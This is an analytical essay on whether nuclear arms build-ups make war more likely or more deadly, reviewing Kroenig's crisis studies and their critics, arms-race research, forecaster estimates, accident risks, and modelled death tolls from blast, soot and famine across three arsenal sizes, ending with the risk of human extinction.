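Kroenig tested his theory on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. His 52 observations came from only 26 pairs of states, with each pair counted twice, once for each state. States with more warheads won more often. If warhead numbers made no difference, a link this strong would appear by chance only about three times in 1,000.

*Survivability not Superiority* (Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, 2013) found that this figure was far too low. A coding error had grouped the 26 pairs into 17. Fixing it raised the figure to about 4 in 100, and a better adjustment for the small sample raised it to 7 in 100, above the usual cut-off of 5 for statistical significance. The result was also not significant without Britain and France, which were allies of the United States. The paper questioned several cases as well, noting that France had no usable weapon during the 1961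 Berlin crisis and that it was unclear whether India or Pakistan had more warheads in 1999.

They found a more consistent link between winning and having a secure second strike, as Jervis would expect, but warned against drawing strong conclusions from so little data. Scouras and a colleague also re-analysed Kroenig's cases and found that the inferior side was significantly less likely to win. However, the estimates for both sides were very uncertain, and even the superior side could not count on winning.

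Kroenig's main opponents, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, pointed out in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part II* (2013) that the superior side won only 10 of his 20 crises, and compared this to tossing a coin. The comparison is unfair because a crisis can also end in stalemate, so the inferior side did not win all of the other ten. They have a better objection to some of the victories he counted. He treated the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 as an American win, for example, but the United States was trying to stop China from acting, not to make it give something up.

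Sechser and Fuhrmann ran a larger test in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book. They used 210 episodes from 1918 to 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force. They counted a threat as successful if the target met every demand without the challenger having to use force.

| Challenger | Threats that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Had nuclear weapons | 20% |
| Had no nuclear weapons | 32% |
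| Had nuclear weapons when its target had none | 16% |
| All other cases | 33% |

They also tested the number of warheads, the ratio between the two arsenals and the difference between them. None of these predicted success. However, only ten threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded, so their study is also based on few cases.

In an online exchange, Kroenig (2013) objected that militarily weaker states did better in some of Sechser and Fuhrmann's models, which he considered bizarre and took as a sign of faulty data. Another possible explanation is that strong states make bigger demands, so their threats fail about as often as anyone else's. But a post on Duck of Minerva pointed out that this defence creates a problem for Sechser and Fuhrmann, because if strength can matter in bargaining without raising success rates, so can nuclear weapons.

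They checked for such effects and found that nuclear-armed states were less likely than others to make threats over territory or leadership, the highest stakes. Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, still think both camps neglect how states get into crises. A state that expects to lose can usually stay out, so the states that do enter crises are evenly matched and the balance of warheads predicts little. They expect the balance to matter when the threat comes as a surprise. An earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), put the success rate of nuclear threats at 30 per cent.

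Much also depends on how historians interpret a few events. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States had nearly eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, concluded that the United States still had no military incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Critics in *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (2019) disagreed. Because specialists cannot agree on even the best-documented nuclear crisis, the coding of the other 19 deserves little confidence.

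### Whether arms races precede wars

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Twenty-three of the 28 disputes preceded by an arms race ended in war, compared with three of the other 71.

Critics objected that many of Wallace's 23 cases were pairs of countries in the two world wars, which he had counted as separate wars. In 1983, Paul Diehl combined such cases and used a different measure of an arms race. He found that only three of the 12 disputes that followed a build-up by both sides led to war. Ten of the 13 wars in his data did not follow such a build-up.

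Later studies partly supported Wallace. Susan Sample found that build-ups did make disputes more likely to become wars, but that this link disappeared among major powers after 1945. In 2005 Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison identified arms races among long-term rivals without first looking for disputes, and found that rivals in arms races were more likely to fight. Governments also arm because they expect a war, so even a firm link would not prove that weapons cause wars. Samuel Huntington, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (1987), suggested that they might do so because an arms race concentrates two states' grievances on each other.

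Nearly all this evidence comes from races in armies, battleships and aircraft. Sample's finding that the link disappeared fits the idea that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious, but it doesn't show that larger arsenals make them more cautious.

Evidence from the nuclear age is also limited. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Do more nukes really mean more nuclear crises?* (2015) notes that the superpowers signed two arms-control treaties in 1972 and put nuclear forces on alert the next year, during a war in the Middle East. RealClearWire's *Is Man or Machine the Greater Nuclear Danger?* (2025) argues that the number of crises in a given year depended more on politics than on stockpiles. If so, stockpiles did little to prevent crises either.

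No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union's first test. The chance of this would have been 46 per cent if the risk of war had been 1 per cent a year throughout, and 68 per cent if the risk had been half that. The record is therefore only about one and a half times as likely at the lower risk, so it is weak evidence for telling the two apart. That difference matters because a build-up that doubles the severity of a war must halve the risk to keep expected harm the same.

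### What forecasters expect

Since history cannot settle the chance of war, researchers have asked people to estimate it. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons*, a guide for people choosing careers, collects estimates made since 2000. Those that specify a death toll include:

| Event | Chance per year | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| A state's nuclear attack kills at least one person | 0.40% | Good Judgment forecasters, 2018 |
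| A nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people | 0.54% | Forecasters with strong records, 2022 |
| A nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people | 0.61% | Nuclear specialists, 2022 |
| A nuclear war kills at least 1 million people | 0.39% | Survey on global catastrophic risks, 2008 |

The order of the first two rows shows how much the answers depend on whom researchers ask and when, because an attack that kills one person must be at least as likely as a state's attack that kills 1,000. The figure for 1,000 deaths also covers terrorism, however. The 2022 forecasters put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4 per cent, and the specialists put it at 8 per cent. Comparing these figures with 80,000 Hours' extrapolation of the same groups' answers for 1,000 deaths suggests that between one in eight and one in five events that kill 1,000 people would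 go on to kill more than a tenth of humanity. In a 2024 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the typical expert gave a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, while the typical forecaster with a strong record gave 1 per cent.

Scouras recounts that President Kennedy put the chance of the Soviet Union going to war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy later said it was at most 1 in 100. Hellman argues that estimates accurate only to within a factor of ten or a hundred can still show whether the risk is acceptable. But they are too rough to show the effect of an arms build-up, which might change the chance of war by a factor of two or less.

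None of the questions in the table asked how the answer would change if arsenals were larger. 80,000 Hours thinks arsenal size and the likelihood of war are connected, because international tension makes governments build more warheads and also makes war more likely. If that is the main reason, cutting warheads without easing the tension would do little to prevent war. But war would also tend to come when arsenals were large, so its expected severity would be higher than today's warhead counts suggest.

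### Accidents, false alarms and theft

*Minimum Deterrence* (2014), a study the Pentagon released, quotes advocates of small arsenals who say that more weapons mean more chances of accident, theft and unauthorised use. If every warhead has the same small chance of an accident each year, doubling the number doubles the expected number of accidents. In practice, the chance depends greatly on how people handle the warheads.

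Loading stored warheads onto bombers and flying them on alert would add more danger than keeping a larger number in a depot. The United States kept armed bombers in the air around the clock until 1968. In January 1961 one of them broke up over North Carolina with two nuclear bombs aboard, and five of the six safety devices on one bomb failed. The US stockpile was still close to its peak when the flights ended, yet only one of the 32 serious nuclear weapon accidents on the Pentagon's list for 1950 to 1980 happened after 1968. In that accident, a technician in Arkansas dropped a tool, which caused a fuel leak, and the missile exploded.

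False alarms come from radars, satellites and the people who interpret them. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of five American missiles was false. In 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile. IEET, a technology think tank, describes a model that follows such events from the first signal through each side's checks to a decision to launch. The model uses different probabilities for periods of calm and high tension.

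The chance that a false alarm leads to a launch depends most on how quickly leaders think they have to act, and that pressure is greater for missiles in silos than for those on submarines. If a country has one serious false alarm every ten years and a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching by mistake each time, two such countries together have a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accidental war. If China became a third such country, the chance would rise by half, however many warheads it had. The number of warheads on alert would still affect how many people died.

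The risk of theft depends more on where warheads are kept than on how many there are. A thousand in one guarded bunker are probably safer from theft than a hundred that soldiers move around near a border. Pakistan's short-range weapons worry analysts for this reason, although its stockpile is small.

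## Expected severity at three arsenal sizes

The break-even rule requires a figure for how much worse a build-up would make a war. Published estimates of direct deaths, soot and famine are enough to calculate a rough one.

### The arsenals and the wars

The calculation compares three arsenals. The first is the roughly 3,470 strategic warheads that the United States and Russia deploy today. It excludes about 550 others in Kristensen and Korda's count of deployed warheads, most of them French or British. The second is a realistic upload, which would give the United States about 3,000 deployed warheads and Russia about 2,600, or 5,600 together. In the third, the United States, Russia and China race back to the Cold War total of about 70,000 warheads. If they deployed 44 per cent of them, as the United States and Russia do with their stockpiles now, they would have about 30,000 on launchers,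 and the calculation assumes 10,000 for each country.

It also allows for three kinds of war:

- In a small war, ten warheads explode, whatever the size of the arsenals. Five hit cities and kill 180,000 people each, and five hit military targets and kill 8,000 each, which makes about 1 million deaths.
- In an attack on forces, half of the deployed warheads explode, all on military targets. Each kills 8,000 people, near the middle of the range in the American studies, and no smoke reaches the stratosphere.
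- In a general war, half of the deployed warheads explode, and a fifth of those explode in or next to cities, as in the National Academies' American-Russian scenario.

The illustrative weights are 60 per cent for the small war, 25 per cent for the attack on forces and 15 per cent for the general war. Nobody knows the true values, but forecasters' answers implied that between one in eight and one in five nuclear events that killed 1,000 people would go on to kill more than a tenth of humanity. The 15 per cent weight for general war falls in that range.

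The estimate of deaths in a general war uses the invented country whose largest city has 10 million people and where one warhead kills at most 1 million. If 175 warheads hit cities in each of two such countries, about 112 million people would die. Luisa Rodriguez's estimates for American and Russian cities total 104 million. The calculation counts 8,000 deaths for each of the other warheads.

For soot, the Academies' 400 warheads in or next to cities suggest about 36 Tg, and soot grows roughly with the square root of the number of warheads. If $c$ warheads explode in or next to cities, the soot loading in teragrams is

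$$S = 36 \times \sqrt{\frac{c}{400}}$$

The 2022 famine study gives the number of people without food at six soot loadings. The calculation interpolates linearly between those points and counts everyone without food as a death.

| General war | Today's forces | After an upload | Three-way race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed strategic warheads | 3,470 | 5,600 | 30,000 |
| Explosions | 1,735 | 2,800 | 15,000 |
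| Explosions in or next to cities | 350 | 560 | 3,000 |
| Direct deaths in cities | 112 million | 123 million | 225 million |
| Direct deaths elsewhere | 11 million | 18 million | 96 million |
| Soot | 34 Tg | 43 Tg | 99 Tg |
| Famine deaths | 1,880 million | 2,340 million | 3,940 million |
| **Total deaths** | **2,003 million** | **2,481 million** | **4,261 million** |

For today's forces, expected severity is 0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 14 + 0.15 × 2,003, or about 305 million deaths.

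| Kind of war | Weight | Today's forces | After an upload | Three-way race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small war | 60% | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Attack on forces | 25% | 14 million | 22 million | 120 million |
| General war | 15% | 2,003 million | 2,481 million | 4,261 million |
| **Expected severity** | | **305 million** | **378 million** | **670 million** |

The upload increases deployed warheads by 61 per cent and expected severity by 24 per cent. The three-way race multiplies warheads by almost nine and expected severity by 2.2. To keep expected deaths from rising, the upload would have to cut the yearly chance of war by about a fifth, and the race would have to cut it by 55 per cent.

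Nearly all of the expected severity comes from the general war, and famine alone accounts for more than nine-tenths of it.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The table repeats the calculation with one assumption changed in each row. All the figures are expected severity in millions of deaths.

| Assumption changed | Today's forces | After an upload | Three-way race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 305 | 378 | 670 |
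| Leaders fire no more warheads than they would today | 305 | 305 | 311 |
| All the extra warheads go to silos and other forces | 305 | 308 | 353 |
| Firestorms are rare, so smoke causes no famine | 23 | 27 | 79 |
| Each side builds a defence, and its enemies answer it | 351 | 417 | 752 |
| General war has a weight of 20%, not 15%, after a build-up | 305 | 502 | 883 |

In the defence row, each government fears that its enemy's defence will stop a third of its warheads, so it fires 50 per cent more. The defence actually stops a tenth of them, so 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 times as many warheads arrive. Without the extra warheads, the same defence would have cut today's figure by about 7 per cent.

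Assuming that firestorms don't occur changes the total most, cutting today's figure by over 90 per cent. The proportional effect of the upload barely changes, at 21 per cent without famine and 24 per cent with it. Famine matters even if firestorms are doubtful. With only a one in ten chance that the famine estimates were right, famine would still add 28 million deaths to today's average, more than the 23 million from everything else.

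The effect of the upload depends on how governments would use the extra warheads. If leaders would not fire them, or would fire them only at silos and bases, the upload adds at most 1 per cent. This is the strongest argument that a modest build-up would not make a war worse, but it assumes that governments would keep to their targeting plans during a nuclear war.

Expected deaths depend as much on the probability given to each size of war as on the physical effects of the explosions. Moving four percentage points from the small war to the general war adds about 80 million deaths to today's figure, slightly more than the whole upload does. An arms race could therefore do more harm by making escalation slightly more likely than by adding explosions, or it could offset the harm from those explosions by making escalation slightly less likely.

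The calculation probably understates the severity of attacks on forces. Some military targets are in or near cities, and the method used by Toon's team implies that a large attack on American bases, refineries and harbours would produce about 21 Tg of soot. If an attack on forces produced even 16 Tg, 926 million people would be without food, and today's expected severity would rise by about 230 million. Planners might therefore save more lives by removing urban targets from a counterforce list than by forgoing an upload.

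Famine deaths are also uncertain for any given amount of soot, because they depend on trade and on what people eat. The forum post *Famine deaths due to the climatic effects of nuclear war* allows for a 100-fold range of deaths from the same amount of soot.

### The average and the worst case

Larger arsenals could not make the worst possible war much more severe than it would be today. If all 3,470 warheads exploded over cities, they would produce about 133 Tg of soot, based on square-root scaling from the 2022 study's war of 4,400 warheads and 150 Tg. About 4.9 billion of the 6.7 billion people the study covered would then be without food, compared with 5.3 billion in the 150 Tg war.

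Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, now estimate that famine would kill about 6 billion people in the 150 Tg war. They think current models probably understate the harm, because the models leave out fallout and the loss of transport, fertiliser, seeds and labour. In 2027, a United Nations panel is due to publish its own study of the effects of nuclear war.

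A build-up mainly makes the worst outcomes easier to reach. With today's forces, 3,470 warheads would hit cities only if every warhead worked and was used against a city. After the three-way race, about one in nine would be enough, so the same number could hit cities even if most warheads failed, were destroyed or were used against silos.

The average and the worst case can therefore change separately. If governments aimed all their extra warheads at silos, the average after an upload would hardly change, but the worst case would rise because leaders could re-aim those warheads at cities during the war. If doubt about firestorms means there is an even chance that smoke would cause no famine, the average for today's forces falls to about 164 million deaths, but the worst case is still billions.

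### How harm grows with the size of a war

Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge argues that harm at first rises faster than the size of a war, then levels off. In his example, multiplying the Hiroshima bomb's 70,000 to 140,000 deaths by 100 gives 7 million to 14 million deaths for 100 such bombs. The 2022 study's estimate, which includes famine, is about 280 million.

Ruhl's guide for donors, *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (2023), gives several reasons for the steep part of the curve. Larger wars are more likely to cool the climate, and severe cooling is more likely to make societies collapse. Both processes may have thresholds. Crops can survive only so many days of frost, and a government may be able to absorb only so many refugees before its institutions fail. The curve levels off as attackers run out of useful targets and additional soot has less effect.

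The calculation for the three arsenals gives a similar curve. The small war kills about 100,000 people per explosion. A general war kills about 1.15 million per explosion with today's forces, 890,000 after an upload, and 280,000 after the three-way race. If this is right, the United States and Russia are already past the steepest part of the curve, while India and Pakistan are still on it. Ruhl's argument therefore supports keeping a war small once it has started, his main recommendation, more strongly than it supports opposing an upload.

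The steep part of the curve depends almost entirely on smoke. Without famine, deaths per explosion fall from about 100,000 in the small war to 71,000, 50,000 and 21,000 in the general wars. Collapse could make the curve steep again, but nobody has a good estimate of how many explosions that would take.

One objection is that the first explosion might do more harm than any later one, by ending the restraint that has kept governments from using nuclear weapons since 1945. Ruhl finds the historical evidence mixed. In the Second World War, governments observed limits on bombing cities for several months, then abandoned them. But Syria's use of chemical weapons in the 2010s did not lead other states to use them widely. Other countries condemned Syria, and the United States and its allies launched limited strikes in response. Few such cases exist, and none involves a weapon as destructive as a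 nuclear bomb. If the objection is right, the 1 million deaths estimated for the small war leave out the harm from later wars that the small war would make more likely.

### A long nuclear war

Two sides with large arsenals could also keep using nuclear weapons for months or years. Ruhl notes that scholars have barely studied this possibility. Soot from new fires would replace soot that fell out of the stratosphere, so the cooling could last much longer than in the famine studies, which assume that a war is over in a week.

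As a rough calculation, suppose a third of the soot falls out each year. The 34 Tg from a general war with today's forces would then shrink to about 10 Tg in three years. To keep the loading at 34 Tg for those three years, the two sides would have to add about 11 Tg a year, for a total of 68 Tg. Later warheads would have to hit less densely built places, because the cities already hit would have burned. By the square-root rule, twice as much soot takes four times as many warheads, or about 1,400 on cities instead of 350.

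Today's forces could hardly do this, because half of the deployed warheads would already have exploded and the enemy would have destroyed many of the rest. After the three-way race, the three countries would have about 40,000 more warheads in storage. They could use these warheads only if launchers, crews and a working chain of command survived, and the first week of the war might destroy all of those.

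A long war would also do more harm per tonne of soot. The 2022 study assumes that people eat all their stored food in the first year, so they would have no reserves for any additional year of cold. Continued fighting would keep ports closed and stop farmers from planting. The figure of 670 million for the three-way race leaves out these effects, so it may be too low.

### Whether survivors could rebuild

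A nuclear war would cause civilisation to collapse if the survivors could no longer maintain modern industry and large-scale government. Many researchers who study human extinction think humanity would eventually recover from such a collapse. If 99 per cent of humanity died, about 80 million people would remain, roughly as many as in 2500 BC, but they would have machines, books and some engineers. Leftover supplies would give them time to restart farming, and they would live in many separate groups, so the others could survive if one failed.

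Haydn Belfield, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, set out three doubts about this view in a 2023 book chapter, which Ruhl summarises. The first is that optimists assume people who fall back to an earlier stage of history can climb up again. Belfield compares modern society to someone high on a "rungless ladder". For example, miners have already used up much of the easily reached coal, so a second industrial revolution might be harder than the first.

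He also points out that no global industrial society has ever collapsed, so past recoveries, such as Europe's after the Black Death, are a weak guide. He thinks the chance that collapse would lead to extinction is low but "not a rounding error from 0%".

He remains unsure what kind of society would recover. Survivors might rebuild under governments much worse than today's, perhaps because the chaos after a war favours militarised dictatorships. 80,000 Hours agrees that a war could change people's values and institutions but thinks the direction is very hard to predict. Survivors might also become more careful with dangerous technology.

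Belfield's point about the lack of precedent is the strongest of the three, but it is a reason to distrust any confident estimate, high or low. The argument about bad governments depends on the claim that collapse tends to produce dictatorship, and there is little evidence for that.

### Whether a nuclear war could kill everyone

Officials have worried about extinction since the early years of the arms race. Robock and colleagues quote Robert Cutler, President Eisenhower's national security assistant, who wrote after a 1958 war exercise that "life on the planet might be extinguished".

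Today's arsenals are much too small to kill everyone with blast. 80,000 Hours estimates that an 800-kiloton warhead kills almost everyone within 2.5 kilometres, an area of about 20 square kilometres. Covering the world's roughly 3.5 million square kilometres of urban land, where only about 55 per cent of people live, would take about 175,000 such warheads with a total yield of 140,000 megatons.

80,000 Hours also says the world's arsenals have never held more than about 15,800 megatons. That is too low, since the American stockpile alone reached 20,491 megatons in 1960, but the error is small compared with 140,000 megatons.

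Its assumption about fire matters more. McKinzie's team considered mass fires that would kill everyone within nine kilometres of a 475-kiloton explosion, an area of about 250 square kilometres. About 14,000 warheads of that size could cover all the urban land on Earth. That is more than the world has now but far fewer than it had in 1986. The attackers would have to spread the warheads perfectly over every town, and billions of people in the countryside would still survive the explosions.

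In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, thinks that firing all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would most likely not cause human extinction. He concludes that there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and that their fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

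Nuclear winter is the more plausible route to extinction. In 1990, when the superpowers still had tens of thousands of warheads, Turco, Toon and colleagues estimated in *Climate and Smoke* that a full-scale war would cool summers in the northern middle latitudes by 10 to 20°C. But even the scientists with the most severe forecasts do not expect cooling alone to kill everyone. The 2022 study found that Australia could still feed itself after a 150 Tg war, mainly with wheat, and other work suggests that New Zealand could too. Luke Oman, who worked with Robock on the 150 Tg simulations, put the chance that such a war would leave no survivors at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

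ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, also think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. They are more worried that it would leave the survivors much less able to deal with other threats, such as a pandemic.

#### Much larger arsenals

Shulman accepts that a war with current arsenals is very unlikely to cause extinction, but thinks the danger could be much higher after an arms race with far more warheads. Besides his argument about cost, he says that governments could design warheads to produce much more lasting radiation. He adds that in an all-out war they might also release engineered diseases and send swarms of drones to kill people in shelters, and that the combination could cause extinction where no single weapon could.

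*Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, the forum post that Shulman was answering, covers only current arsenals, and its author agreed to make that clear. The author thought a shift to weapons with longer-lasting fallout was only about 3 per cent likely in the next 70 years, because such a shift would reduce yields and break with decades of practice.

More smoke alone would probably not kill everyone. Beyond about 100 Tg, additional soot blocks very little more sunlight, though it prolongs the darkness. If a third of the soot falls out each year, doubling the amount adds less than two years of darkness. Two more years without a harvest could be fatal in places that were just getting by, but they seem unlikely to kill everyone in Australia. Shulman's argument therefore depends mainly on the other weapons, which could be dangerous even without a nuclear arms race.

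An arsenal of that size is unlikely, but some forecasters take it seriously. 80,000 Hours reports that users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave about a 10 per cent chance of more than 500,000 warheads by 2075, and a 20 per cent chance of fewer than 50. Only 19 people had answered, so this is weak evidence.

#### Published probabilities

80,000 Hours has collected estimates of the chance that nuclear war will cause an "existential catastrophe", meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some of the estimates cover only extinction or near-extinction.

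| Source | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Vasco Grilo, 2024 | Extinction by 2100 | About 1 in 2 billion |
| Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, 2015 | "Infinite impact" within 100 years | 0.01% |
| Forecasters with strong records, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.07% |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 0.1% |
| Nuclear specialists, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.55% |
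| Conference on global catastrophic risks, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 1% |
| David Denkenberger, 2018 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | About 20% |

The highest estimate is more than 400 million times the lowest. Different definitions explain some of the gap, since Denkenberger's figure includes catastrophes that people would survive. The method of averaging also matters. The median answer among the 2022 specialists was 0.55 per cent, but combining the same answers another way gives 0.08 per cent. 80,000 Hours itself guesses about 0.01 per cent.

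The 2022 answers also imply a much higher chance of near-extinction after a very large war than Oman estimated. The forecasters gave a 4 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 0.07 per cent chance that they would leave fewer than 5,000 people. Together, these suggest that about 1 in 60 such disasters would nearly end the species. The specialists' answers suggest 1 in 15, and Oman's highest figure is 1 in 10,000. The groups may have allowed for disease, further wars or larger future arsenals, which Oman left out, but people are also bad at estimating very small probabilities.

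The risk of extinction barely affects expected severity if severity counts only deaths among people alive at the time. If one in a thousand general wars after the three-way race killed all 8.2 billion people, expected severity would rise from 670 million deaths by less than 1 million. The risk matters much more to people who, like Ord and Belfield, also count the generations who would never be born.
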